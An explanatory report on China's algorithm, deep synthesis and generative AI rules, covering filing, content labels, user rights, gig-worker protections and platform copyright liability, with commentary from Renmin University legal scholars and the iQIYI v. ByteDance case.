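# Renmin University's Future Rule of Law Institute on China's Algorithm and Generative AI Rules

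## The institute, its scholars and the three rules

The Future Rule of Law Institute (未来法治研究院) at Renmin University of China in Beijing studies the law of digital technology. Between 2021 and 2023 China issued three sets of rules in that field, and legal scholars at Renmin explained, defended and criticised them. The first set governs the algorithms that choose what people see online, the second covers synthetic media such as face-swap videos, and the third covers generative AI services such as chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator that belongs to both the Communist Party and the government, led the work on all three. Much of the scholars' commentary concerns which services must register with the CAC, how AI-made material must be labelled, when a provider is responsible for harmful output, and what data may go into a model.

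The institute has two English names because the Chinese one translates awkwardly. "Future Rule of Law Institute" is the literal translation, while "Institute of Law and Technology" describes the field. The second name appears in Future Forum's *The Youth Council (Honorary)*, a profile of Guo Rui, an associate professor of law at Renmin and a researcher at the institute. He also directs a Center for Social Responsibility and Governance, and his subjects include corporate law, financial regulation and the ethics of AI. The profile is undated, and the latest work it lists is from May 2019.

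Wang Ying wrote one of the more detailed early readings of the algorithm rules. The entry for Wang in *Shutting Algorithms into a Legal Cage* describes the author as a legal scholar from Renmin and mentions no post at the institute. Ding Xiaodong published a journal article on the regulation of algorithms in 2022. All these writings express personal views, and a signed opinion would not be the institute's position even if its author held a post there.

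### The three rules

The Algorithm Provisions came first. The CAC released a draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September, according to *Translation* (2021) by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy into English. The CAC approved the final text at a meeting on 16 November. It issued the rules on 31 December jointly with the industry and public security ministries and the national market regulator, which handles competition and consumer protection. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022.

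The recommendation rules cover more than recommending content. Article 2, as translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Translation*, covers algorithms that generate or synthesise content, personalise it, rank it, filter searches, or dispatch and make decisions. A delivery platform that assigns orders to riders therefore falls under the same rules as a news feed. The purposes listed in Article 1 are to promote socialist core values, safeguard national security and the public interest, protect the rights of citizens and organisations, and help internet services develop.

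The Deep Synthesis Provisions followed a year later. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, dates the draft to 28 January 2022, the signing to 25 November, and entry into force to 10 January 2023. The same bodies issued them as before, except for the market regulator. "Deep synthesis" means using deep learning and similar methods to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The rules were meant to keep misleading or politically sensitive material from spreading, and to protect people whose data or likeness someone else uses. Because they cover text, they already applied to tools like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five days after the signing. Sheehan notes, however, that the drafters had not foreseen how capable or popular such tools would become.

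That gap led to the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The CAC published a draft in April 2023. The lawyer Li (李, 2024) records in *机遇与挑战｜生成式人工智能法律合规* that seven bodies issued the final text on 13 July and that it took effect on 15 August. The industry and public security ministries signed again with the CAC, joined this time by the ministries of education and of science and technology, the broadcasting regulator, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. The Measures apply to services that offer generated content to the public in mainland China. Their stated purposes are to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security and rights.

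### What it means that these are departmental rules

All three texts are departmental rules (部门规章), the form in which Chinese ministries and agencies legislate. They rank below statutes passed by the national legislature and administrative regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. Wang's article, in the translation published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Chinese algorithm law as having three layers: older statutes on particular sectors, such as the E-Commerce Law; data laws, chiefly the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021; and joint departmental rules, which include the Algorithm Provisions.

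The Algorithm Provisions spell out some practical effects of the lower rank. Under Article 2, any differing provision in a statute or administrative regulation prevails. Article 31 applies the same order to penalties. For example, a provider that fails to review its algorithms regularly faces whatever penalty a statute or administrative regulation sets. The Provisions' own sanctions apply only if neither sets one. These begin with a warning and an order to correct the fault. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The Provisions set no fine for breaches of the articles on children, gig workers and consumers, and under Article 32 the authorities apply other laws and rules instead.

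Much of the rules' force therefore comes from outside their texts, and a scholar who finds that one of them conflicts with a statute can raise a legal objection, which is stronger than a complaint about policy.

### From public draft to final text

Sheehan describes the process that the Algorithm Provisions and the Deep Synthesis Provisions appear to have followed. One of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus writes a first version with outside advice, then circulates it to the CAC's other bureaus and later to other ministries and agencies. The CAC next publishes a draft under its own name and invites comments from experts, companies and citizens. After revision, the text goes to the ministries again, and those with a stake in the subject may sign the final version.

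By the time the public sees a draft, then, officials have already consulted on it twice. The draft can still change a good deal. The two DigiChina translations of the Algorithm Provisions make it possible to compare the texts directly:

| Matter | Draft, August 2021 | Final text, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bodies | CAC alone | CAC and three others |
| Making search and ranking rules transparent | A duty | Encouraged only |
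| Online news | No separate article | Permit required; ban on generating fake news |
| Older users | No separate article | Services must meet their needs and guard against fraud |
| Gig workers | General duty to ensure their rights | Express mention of pay, rest and holidays |
| Fines | 5,000 to 30,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |

The revisions softened a rule on transparency for companies, and the CAC dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased" user tags, the categories that platforms attach to people to target recommendations. The maximum fine, however, more than tripled. Some changes suggest the influence of a particular ministry. The draft mentioned improper competition in a long list of forbidden practices, while the final text gives monopoly and unfair competition their own article. Both Sheehan and Toner et al. connect that article with the arrival of the market regulator.

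DigiChina's translation of the August draft already has an article on protecting gig workers, though Sheehan lists this protection among the additions made between the draft and the final version. Only the specific wording on pay and rest came later.

The Interim Measures changed more sharply, and in about three months. Kawashima (川島, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of the balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules, describes the April draft as strongly controlling, with duties that ran from the development of a model to the service itself. Kawashima sees the July text as an abrupt turn towards innovation. A scholar's comment on generative AI from the spring of 2023 may therefore criticise wording that did not survive into the final rules.

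### Three places where scholars comment

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes approving explanations of its rules on its own website. One of them, *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, appeared on 3 March 2022, two days after the Algorithm Provisions took effect. The CSIS translation credits the CAC and names no individual author, so the piece cannot be taken as the view of anyone at the institute. It presents the Provisions as the world's first specific legal rules of their kind and identifies four principles in them: joining ethics to law, sharing governance among state, industry and citizens, matching duties to the type of service, and giving security and development equal weight. It comes closest to criticism when it says that the registration system and others like it need further refinement.

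A text of this kind is good evidence of how the regulator wants people to understand a rule, but poor evidence of a scholar's private doubts, since the CAC is unlikely to publish an attack on its own work. It is not always a reliable guide to the rule's wording either. The commentary quotes Article 8 as banning algorithms that offend "public order and good manners", which is the language of the August draft; the final article refers to laws, regulations, ethics and morals. The commentary also cites Article 19 for graded supervision, as in the draft, although the final text moved this to Article 23. A few lines later it correctly cites Article 19 for the protection of older people. Perhaps the author began from the draft and updated only some of the references.

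The legal and business press expresses more doubt. Wang's article ran in Caijing E-Law, which CSIS's *Original Source* entry describes as a publication of the business magazine Caijing on legal issues in technology. Wang generally approves of the Algorithm Provisions and praises them for covering the design of algorithms as well as their results, but questions whether the new powers for users will work technically and says this remains to be seen in practice. The criticism is sympathetic and starts from the CAC's official explanation of the risks. Wang wrote after the Provisions came out in January 2022 but before they took effect in March, so there was no enforcement to assess. The article is best read as a specialist's first reaction, useful for what Wang noticed in the text and expected to cause trouble.

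Scholars use law journals to set out general theories. In *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*, published in *Frontiers of Law in China*, Ding (2022) starts from the claim that algorithms are not neutral in their values and that the law should regulate them. Ding identifies three traditional legal tools, which are making companies disclose their algorithms, giving people rights over their personal data, and prohibiting discrimination, but warns against applying them mechanically. Readers can learn from such a general argument why a scholar favours one type of rule over another, but they learn less about how the CAC will apply a particular article. Journals also publish slowly, so their papers are a weak guide to a regulatory text that may change within months.

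### How scholars' ideas reach the regulator

This commentary alone does not show that officials listened. Sheehan gives the fullest account of how they might have, drawing partly on conversations with people who advised on the drafting. The CAC knows how to control online content but has less in-house expertise in the technical and legal details of AI, so it consults widely. A single regulation may involve more than a hundred outside experts. Some only give general feedback, while others draft parts of the text, at times as members of a formal drafting group.

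The CAC's choice of experts depends partly on which bureau is in charge, because each bureau head may have their own contacts and may prefer lawyers or engineers. Sheehan infers that the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the Algorithm Provisions and the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and that the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the generative AI rules. If so, a law professor with good access to the drafting of the first two may have had less access when the generative AI rules were drafted in 2023.

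Sheehan's examples show how indirect the influence can be. The legal academic Liu Deliang called for a register of algorithms in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment that he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The CAC created such a register years later. Liu's proposal could have inspired it, but so could New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, which Sheehan reports that an expert consulted on the Algorithm Provisions pointed to. The influence is easier to trace for the provisions on gig workers. Sociologists had studied delivery riders for years, a magazine drew on their research for an exposé in September 2020, and the article caused a public outcry. Advisers to the drafting told Sheehan that this led to the provisions. Companies also influenced the rules. In 2020 the research arm of the technology group Tencent promoted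 the term "deep synthesis" as a milder alternative to "deepfake", and the CAC adopted it.

Sheehan names several academics who shape the debate, including Zhang Linghan, Liang Zheng, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, but nobody from the institute or Renmin. This is weak evidence about whether the institute played a part, because the CAC does not always publish the membership of its advisory groups, and Sheehan's study covers only the first two rules in detail, leaving the debates over generative AI to a later paper.

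Guo does have a documented role in policy, but it is in technical standards. According to Future Forum, he sits on the AI subcommittee of China's national committee for information technology standards and is lead expert of an official research group on AI ethics. He helped draft the country's first white paper on AI standardisation, published in 2018, and led the drafting of a report on the ethical risks of AI in 2019. This work involved him in official discussions of AI before the CAC drafted any of the three rules, but it does not show that he or the institute contributed to their wording.

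## Algorithm filing, graded supervision and user rights

Article 24 of the Algorithm Provisions requires providers of recommendation services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", as Toner and colleagues translate it, to file their algorithms with the CAC. Such services can sway what people think or bring them together to act. Within ten working days of launching the service, the provider must submit its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to make public. It receives a filing number in return. The provider must report any later change within ten working days and cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing the service.

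If the papers are complete, the national or provincial office must accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a filing number and publish the entry. The provider then shows the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information. The online filing system opened on the day the Provisions took effect, and ordinary users can also search it, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022).

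Under a licence, by contrast, nobody may operate without the authority's prior consent. Article 13 of the Provisions mentions one such licence, the permit for online news. For other recommendation services, the filing deadline starts to run only after launch, and the only ground for refusal in Article 25 is missing documents. Wang Youhai (王由海, 2023) describes the same logic in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a study of administrative filing in general: the state imposes a duty to report so that it can gather information and supervise, but it does not forbid the activity.

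Article 27 separately requires the same providers to carry out a safety assessment under "relevant State regulations". Article 28 allows the CAC and other departments to conduct their own assessments, suggest corrections and set a deadline. The Provisions themselves allow fines for failing to file, but not for skipping the safety assessment.

The Provisions do not define the services that must file. Providers have to use the definition in the CAC's 2018 rules on safety assessment, as Liu Tianlong (刘田龙, 2025) explains in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article on the weaknesses of the filing duty. The 2018 rules list forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, mini-programs and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilise people. They also cover services that include such a function as an extra, so a shopping app with a discussion board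 could qualify.

### The same trigger for generative AI

The two later sets of rules kept this trigger. The Deep Synthesis Provisions extended the duty to companies that supply the technology behind a service, as the lawyers Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026) note in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of China's AI rules. Article 17 of the Interim Measures then required generative AI services that can shape opinion or mobilise people to undergo a safety assessment, and to make, amend and cancel filings under the Algorithm Provisions rather than through a new procedure.

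This was a small legal step. The law firm Guantao (观韬) points out in its filing guide for companies, *企业如何正确认识算法备案？*, that the three kinds of service are not parallel categories. The Algorithm Provisions already cover algorithms that generate or synthesise content, which include both deep synthesis and generative AI.

On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, quote the store's explanation, which referred to the Deep Synthesis Provisions and to missing licences, including one from the industry ministry. Guantao reports a suggestion that missing algorithm filings may also have played a part. If so, the store was treating filing as a condition of sale, although the Algorithm Provisions allow a provider to launch before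 filing.

### The official case for filing

The CAC's commentary of 3 March 2022 presents filing as an example of "flexible governance". According to the commentary, filing serves to collect information, publish information and encourage companies to govern themselves. The commentary says filing needs refinement but offers no specific proposals.

Of the commentary's four principles, graded and classified supervision matters most here. Article 23 of the Provisions requires the authorities to build such a system based on a service's power over public opinion, its type of content, its number of users, the importance of its data and how far it interferes with users' behaviour. According to the commentary, the Provisions already apply grading in two ways. Services with power over public opinion must file their algorithms and assess themselves because they pose risks to national security, and Articles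 18 to 21 deal separately with children, older people, workers and consumers.

The filing requirement is cruder than Article 23 suggests. A service either has to file or does not, and under Article 24 a platform with hundreds of millions of users must submit the same papers as a small forum. Liu similarly complains that the forms do not require more detail when the risk is higher.

*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) provides evidence on the first two functions. Sheehan and Du read the first thirty public entries, which the CAC released in August 2022, and then the user manual for companies. The public entries were usually a page long and gave almost no detail. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, describes an algorithm anyone could have guessed, which adds up search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplies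 the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

The CAC receives considerably more information than filing makes public. According to the manual, companies must name every data set used to train the model and its source, state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the CAC gets the code. They also cite a report of a meeting where staff of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. The CAC may therefore be unable to use everything it collects.

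The third function is harder to judge. Liu describes forms on which companies state who is responsible for algorithm security and how they meet their duties. Companies are also expected to set up a dedicated body and emergency procedures. A company that does all this has changed how it works, but the self-assessments are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether one was done carefully or as a formality.

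### Wang Ying on tags, manipulation and discrimination

Wang starts from the harm that algorithms do to people and looks for the article that answers each kind.

| Harm | Wang's example | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | A social app records a taste for vulgar or ostentatious content and supplies more of it | 10, 17 |
| Manipulating readers | News feeds that show people only what they already like; rigged search rankings | 12, 14, 17, 18 |
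| Manipulating workers | Delivery apps that squeeze their riders | 20 |
| Discriminating on price | Sellers that set prices by each customer's preferences | 21 |

The matching is accurate except at the end, where Wang lists Articles 31 to 34 as the liability articles. Article 34 only specifies who interprets the rules.

Wang approves of the CAC's decision to drop the ban on "discriminatory or biased" user tags. Wang argues that those words were too broad and elastic, and that a ban limited to keywords for unlawful or harmful information is more lenient and easier to apply. Wang is right that it is easier to apply, since a company can check its tags against a list of forbidden terms. But the narrower ban misses many of the tags that make discrimination possible. "Rarely compares prices" is neither unlawful nor harmful information, so Article 10 lets a platform attach it to a customer, and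 the platform breaks the law only when it uses the tag to charge that customer unreasonably more.

Article 17 requires providers to offer users either an option that ignores their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off, and to let them choose or delete the tags used to target them. The CAC's commentary cites the tag-management function as proof that the drafters had balanced several interests. Wang's technical doubts centre on this function, because a tag is not the same as personal information and the 2021 statute's right to delete personal information is therefore an uncertain model for deleting tags.

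An IT professional's account in CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translated article from 2022, helps explain the doubt. An internet company typically holds thousands or tens of thousands of facts, or "features", about an ordinary user. Engineers derive new features from these, such as "considerable buying power" from a phone model and a shopping list. A deep learning system then transforms the features again, layer by layer, into values that often have no real-world meaning. If a user deletes the "buying power" tag, the phone model and shopping list remain, and the system can reach the same conclusion from them.

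The same author tested the switch for turning off personalisation. Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and the shopping app Taobao both had one, but several major apps hid theirs so well that even a professional needed some time to find it. The article suggests requiring users' express permission before personalisation starts. That would remove the incentive to hide the switch, though companies could still press people to agree.

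### Ding Xiaodong's alternative

Ding doubts that such general rights and duties can regulate algorithms effectively. He argues that making companies disclose their algorithms may be technically impossible or give people no useful information, and that disclosure helps users game the system and can infringe intellectual property. Rights over personal data are hard for individuals to exercise, and if they go too far, big data and algorithms cannot operate effectively. Bans on discrimination are difficult because much discrimination does not come from the machine, and neither neutral treatment nor social equality is easy to achieve.

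Ding argues that all these failures arise because lawmakers neglect the setting in which an algorithm operates. Algorithms differ according to who uses them, on whom and in what field. He therefore proposes regulating case by case to make each algorithm accountable, and writing specific rules on disclosure, data rights and discrimination on that basis. He does not want to abolish the three tools.

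He applied the idea to the right to an explanation in March 2023, at a workshop held by the Peking University School of Transnational Law. According to the school's summary, he argued that this right should not have an absolute, fixed scope. He said companies should regulate themselves continuously and give a general explanation in advance, so that people distrust automated decisions less.

Some empirical evidence supports his doubts about individual rights. In *算法悖论与制度因应*, Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (许可、程华, 2022) report a large survey of Chinese users, which found that people worry a great deal about algorithms but do not act on that worry, partly because recommendations are convenient. A right that users must exercise on their own initiative will do little for them.

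His case against disclosure is weaker. An Jincheng (安晋城, 2023), in *算法透明层次论*, argues that explainable AI has developed quickly and now offers several levels of transparency, some centred on the model and others on the user. An also argues that transparency is valuable in itself because it checks the power of algorithms and protects human dignity, so a disclosure can still be worthwhile even if it changes no outcome. The two positions are fairly close in practice, since An recommends a mixture of flexible and strict rules, which leaves room for differences between settings.

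### A food delivery app

A delivery app makes a good test because it ranks restaurants, can vary prices between customers and assigns orders to riders.

Companies do seem to file algorithms that assign delivery orders, since Sheehan and Du mention filings that deal with harm to food delivery workers, though it is not obvious that assigning orders sways public opinion. Companies use the filing to tell the CAC about the data and their own view of the risks. Filing does not give riders more time. That is left to Article 20, which covers pay, rest and the design of dispatch algorithms, and applies whether or not the app must file.

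Wang puts most hope in that article. Wang recalls that the delivery platform Meituan replaced its exact delivery times with a flexible period after a magazine exposé in 2020, and expects the Provisions to make such protection routine, so that riders no longer have to wait for an exposé to go viral. There are limited grounds for this expectation, because breaching the article carries no fine. In January 2025, *Governing Algorithmic Chaos in Innovation and Regulation* (Deng, 2025) still described riders, couriers and drivers as "trapped in the algorithm". This is a commentator's description rather than a measure of working conditions, but it gives no sign that the problem had gone away.

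The user rights in Article 17 suit customers better than riders. A customer who switches off personalised rankings can still order dinner. Even if riders count as users, a rider who switches off the dispatch algorithm gets no orders, because the provider must then stop the service.

Under Ding's approach, a regulator would treat each part of the app separately. Riders need to know in advance how the app calculates delivery times and pay, but publishing the full formula might help some of them game it. And the system could hardly assign orders if riders deleted their location data. For customers, a regulator could compare the prices that different groups pay for the same meal, which would reveal discrimination even if nobody had looked at the customers' tags. These applications go beyond what Ding spells out, and his theory leaves open who decides what each setting requires. If the company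 mainly decides, riders depend on the restraint of a business that profits from faster deliveries.

Articles 20 and 21 already tailor duties to a setting, much as Ding recommends, so his criticism applies more strongly to the general rights in Article 17 than to the Provisions as a whole. No version of these rules would solve all the riders' problems. Gilad Abiri, a co-organiser of the 2023 workshop, argued there that regulating dispatch algorithms can to some extent stop an employer's will from replacing the worker's, but cannot do much about poverty.

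### Is filing a licence in disguise?

Scholars disagree about what kind of legal act filing is. Liu sets out four theories. The first is that filing is in substance a licence, because an unfiled product cannot enter the market. The second is that it is official confirmation, by which the state publicly recognises the algorithm. The third is that it is simple notification, which neither shifts risk to the regulator nor excuses the company if harm follows. Liu prefers the fourth, that filing is a "factual act" in which officials collect and store papers without directly affecting anyone's rights. Wang Youhai rejects that classification for administrative filing in general and considers such filing an administrative act that fits none of the established types.

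The dispute matters in practice because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow departmental rules to create licences. If filing is a licence, the CAC lacked the power to introduce it through the Algorithm Provisions alone. Liu's own proposals raise the same problem, because Liu argues that filing is a factual act with a purely formal check but then recommends strict review and firm approval before launch. Liu cites Articles 24 and 25 in support, but Article 24 sets the filing deadline after the service has begun.

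In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee made safety assessment more substantive by publishing basic security requirements for generative AI, which cover training material, models and safety measures. In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑*, a policy paper on such assessments, Jia Kai (贾开) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University writes that this was the first time a national body had specified what an assessment of AI algorithms should examine and by what standards. The requirements were not binding, and Jia expected their effect to depend on how regulators and companies used them.

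China had 748 filed generative AI services at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, the CAC (国家网信办, 2026) announced in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*. The latest 133 included three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion or character.

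The CAC has also introduced a form of grading that is not in the Interim Measures. A service normally files with the national office, but an app that only calls a model someone else has filed registers with the local office. These registrations rose from 435 at the end of 2025 to 955 ten months later, and in September and October 2026 they outnumbered new filings by 224 to 133. Apps already on the market must show which model they use, with its filing number or, for registered apps, a "launch number" (上线编号).

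A user can thus find out which model is behind an app, but critics mainly complain about the filing procedure. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a 2025 article on generative AI filing, finds that the authorities do not fully perform their duties and that the rules for supervising filed algorithms are incomplete. It recommends that officials tell applicants exactly what to correct, apply different review standards to different classes of algorithm, and follow up with random inspections and publish the results.

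## Content labels and provider liability

China's rules call for two kinds of label on AI-made material. A visible label is text, sound or a graphic that users will notice, such as a line of text beside a chatbot's answer. An embedded label sits in the file's data, where software can read it but users will not normally see it. According to the CAC's explanation of its newest labelling rules, carried by zgm.cn, labels alert the audience and help officials trace the material to its source.

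The Deep Synthesis Provisions introduced both embedded labels (Article 16) and visible ones (Article 17). The consultancy Asia Growth Partners summarises Article 17 as requiring a prominent label for services that could confuse the public. The Interim Measures added very little. Their Article 12 is a single sentence requiring providers to label images, video and other generated content in line with the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

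The CAC, the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator issued the detailed Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in a notice dated 7 March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September, along with national standard GB 45438-2025, which sets out labelling methods with examples. Text needs a written notice or a general symbol at its start, end or middle, or a prominent notice in the interface around it. Audio needs a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal, according to the CAC's *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法* (2025). These visible labels are compulsory only for the services that Article 17 already covered. The embedded label goes into the file's metadata.

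Besides the company that runs the model, the measures impose duties on services that distribute content online, as Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) notes. Platforms must verify, disclose and preserve labels, according to the summary in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). These duties matter because a video made with one company's tool usually reaches viewers through another company's site.

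Commentary by the institute's scholars on the Deep Synthesis Provisions or the 2025 measures is hard to find, and the available criticism comes from outside the institute. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, an article on the labelling duty, finds that the measures give overlapping duties to different companies, set uneven standards and provide no remedies. It calls for a clear principle on what happens when a label is wrong.

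In *人工智能3.0*, a volume by the law firm Zhong Lun (中伦律师事务所), Cai Peng (蔡鹏) describes a case in which a platform's detector marked a user's original work as AI-generated. The platform penalised the user, surnamed Tang, for it. The court held that a company in control of an algorithm owes users a moderate duty to explain its decisions. The platform could not explain this one, so it had breached its contract with Tang. Contract law gave Tang a remedy, but it would not help someone who has no contract with the platform.

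The article on the labelling duty also warns against giving labels too much weight in lawsuits over the content. A label on a face-swap video may mean fewer people are fooled, but it does not replace the consent of the actor whose face appears. A company that forgets the label breaks an administrative rule, but that alone does not prove that the video infringes anyone's rights.

### Duties to the regulator

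The same distinction applies to the rules on harmful output. A provider can have a duty to the state to keep certain content off its service and a separate duty to compensate a person the content has harmed.

The three sets of rules deal mainly with the first. Article 6 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions bars everyone from using deep synthesis services to make content that statutes prohibit, and bars providers and users from making fake news. Article 7 gives the provider the main responsibility for information security. The Interim Measures have their own list of banned output, including incitement to subversion, pornography and "false and harmful information". Officials punish breaches under Article 21, and users may complain to them under Article 18. The Measures don't specify when a court should award compensation.

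The April 2023 draft of the Measures was considerably harsher on providers than the final version. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (Han Kun Law Offices, 2023) compares the two.

| Matter | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's role | Responsible as producer of the content its product generates | Responsible, "in accordance with law", as a producer of online information content |
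| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Bad output | Filter it, and within three months retrain the model or otherwise prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline for the correction |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end their service | Warn, restrict, suspend or end service; keep records and report |
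| Fine where no statute sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The draft's accuracy rule was nearly impossible to obey, since language models make factual mistakes that their developers cannot fully prevent. The final version instead requires providers to make an effort to improve accuracy. The three-month deadline had a similar problem, because a model retrained on one bad answer may still produce another like it. The final text still requires providers to correct the model, through retraining or other means.

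The final version also kept the word "producer". The draft used it for the producer of whatever the product generated, and expressly included companies that let others use a model through a programming interface. The final Article 9 uses a term that the CAC had already defined in its 2019 rules on online content as anyone who makes, copies or publishes such content. Article 22 still includes the interface companies in its definition of a provider. The most natural reading is that a provider answers to the CAC as if it had published the chatbot's words itself.

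It is much less clear whether a civil court should treat the provider the same way. Xiong Qi (熊琦, 2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, complains that China's governance documents do not clearly separate supplying content from supplying a service, so courts have trouble deciding which body of law applies. A content provider is normally liable for its own acts, while a service provider is liable for a user's acts only under certain conditions.

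Institute scholars' views on labels, and on either version of the Measures, are hard to find. Wang Ying's commentary on the Algorithm Provisions treats accountability as one of three responses to algorithmic harm, alongside targeted supervision and new rights for users. But the duties Wang lists under accountability, such as auditing algorithms, reviewing their ethics and preparing for emergencies, are all administrative. Wang mentions that dispatch algorithms have contributed to traffic accidents among delivery riders. An injured rider could not recover hospital costs under any of the articles Wang cites, and would have to sue under general civil law.

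### Zhang Jiyu on the duty of care

The institute's clearest contribution on civil liability is the work on copyright by Zhang Jiyu, a Renmin law scholar who has served as the institute's executive director.

Under copyright law's long-standing "safe harbour", a website that merely hosts its users' uploads can avoid liability by removing infringing material once the copyright owner gives notice. Zhang (2022), in *Jurisprudential Foundation of the Algorithmic Enforcement and Regulation of Law*, argues that practice around the world has gradually moved from this model to checking uploads in advance. Zhang attributes the shift to platforms voluntarily adopting detection software, courts imposing heavier liability, and legislators changing the principles behind their laws.

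Zhang considers automated enforcement essential, but does not think a duty to filter is enough. Zhang wants information to flow lawfully and efficiently, with a balance between algorithmic power, state power and private rights. The paper proposes reliable certification of who owns a work and online panels to settle disputes. Both address a weakness of filters, which can detect that two clips match but cannot determine from the match who owns the original or whether the second use is lawful.

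Zhang and Wang Saifei (2025), in *Duty of Care of Algorithmic Recommendation Service Providers for Copyright Protection*, turn this into a standard for liability. They reject technological neutrality, the idea that the law should not hold a technology responsible for how people use it, in favour of a principle of "digital for good", under which platforms should help to prevent infringement and steer technology towards good uses. They conclude from this principle that recommendation services, under specific conditions, owe a higher duty of care than notice and takedown.

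"Digital for good" could justify almost any duty, so the argument depends on how that principle is limited. Under the proposed limits, courts would judge a service against the technology available in its industry and weigh four factors: the probability of infringement, the damage it would cause, the cost of preventing it, and the protective measures already in the recommendation system.

The first three factors are the terms of a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, a party that omits the precaution is negligent when

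*B* < *P* × *L*.

Greater damage or a higher probability therefore raises the duty, and a higher cost of prevention lowers it. Under Zhang and Wang's fourth factor, a platform gets credit if it has already done a good deal. Their list reads more like a set of considerations for a judge than an equation, which is probably wise, since a court will rarely know *P* precisely.

They also want effective notices, an efficient appeal process and a right for users to ask to have their content restored. Without these, a platform that fears liability has a strong incentive to remove too much content.

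Other Chinese scholars accept a higher duty but draw its limits differently. Yang Yingying (杨莹莹, 2024), in *算法推荐服务提供者注意义务扩张的合理边界*, agrees that the "necessary measures" the law expects can include prevention, but regards recommendation as an auxiliary network service and warns against extending the duty too far. Chu Meng (初萌, 2024), in *算法推荐平台版权注意义务*, argues that recommendation hardly improves a platform's ability to control infringement but makes the platform more of a cause of the harm, because the platform shapes what people see. Chu would therefore limit filtering and focus the duty more on how the system selects and promotes material. This seems a better fit than a general filtering duty for a company whose special contribution is recommendation.

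### iQIYI v. ByteDance

A Beijing court had already faced the problem in a dispute over the television drama *Story of Yanxi Palace*. The streaming company iQIYI held the exclusive online rights. While the show was airing, users of Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, cut it into short videos and uploaded them. Toutiao's algorithm then recommended the clips to other users. ByteDance argued that it had only provided storage space and taken reasonable care.

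*论"算法推荐"视阈下的互联网平台注意义务*, by the lawyers Li Hongjiang and Qiao Yuda (李洪江、乔昱达), dates the Haidian District People's Court's ruling for iQIYI to 21 December 2021. That was ten days before the regulators issued the Algorithm Provisions, so the court applied general civil law. Article 1197 of the Civil Code makes a network service provider jointly liable with a user if it knows or should know of the user's infringement and fails to take necessary measures.

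An article translated by CSIS explains the court's reasoning. CSIS identifies its author as the director of the Competition Law Research Center at Nankai University, so it is not an institute view. iQIYI's warning letters did not include the addresses of the infringing videos. Under a strict notice-and-takedown rule, that omission might have protected ByteDance from liability. The court instead considered how popular the show was, how the algorithm promoted content, how many people watched the clips and what users said about them. It concluded that ByteDance had the means and good reason to know about the infringement.

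The court then judged ByteDance's countermeasures by their results. Many infringing clips had appeared after the date ByteDance said it had begun managing copyright, and it had been slow to deal with them. ByteDance could not escape liability by arguing that its algorithm did not identify what was in a video, because it could still have changed which material was eligible for recommendation, adjusted how the algorithm promoted it, and reviewed clips again once they began to spread. The court found that ByteDance had assisted the infringement and ordered it to pay iQIYI 1.5 million yuan for its losses and 500,000 yuan for its legal costs.

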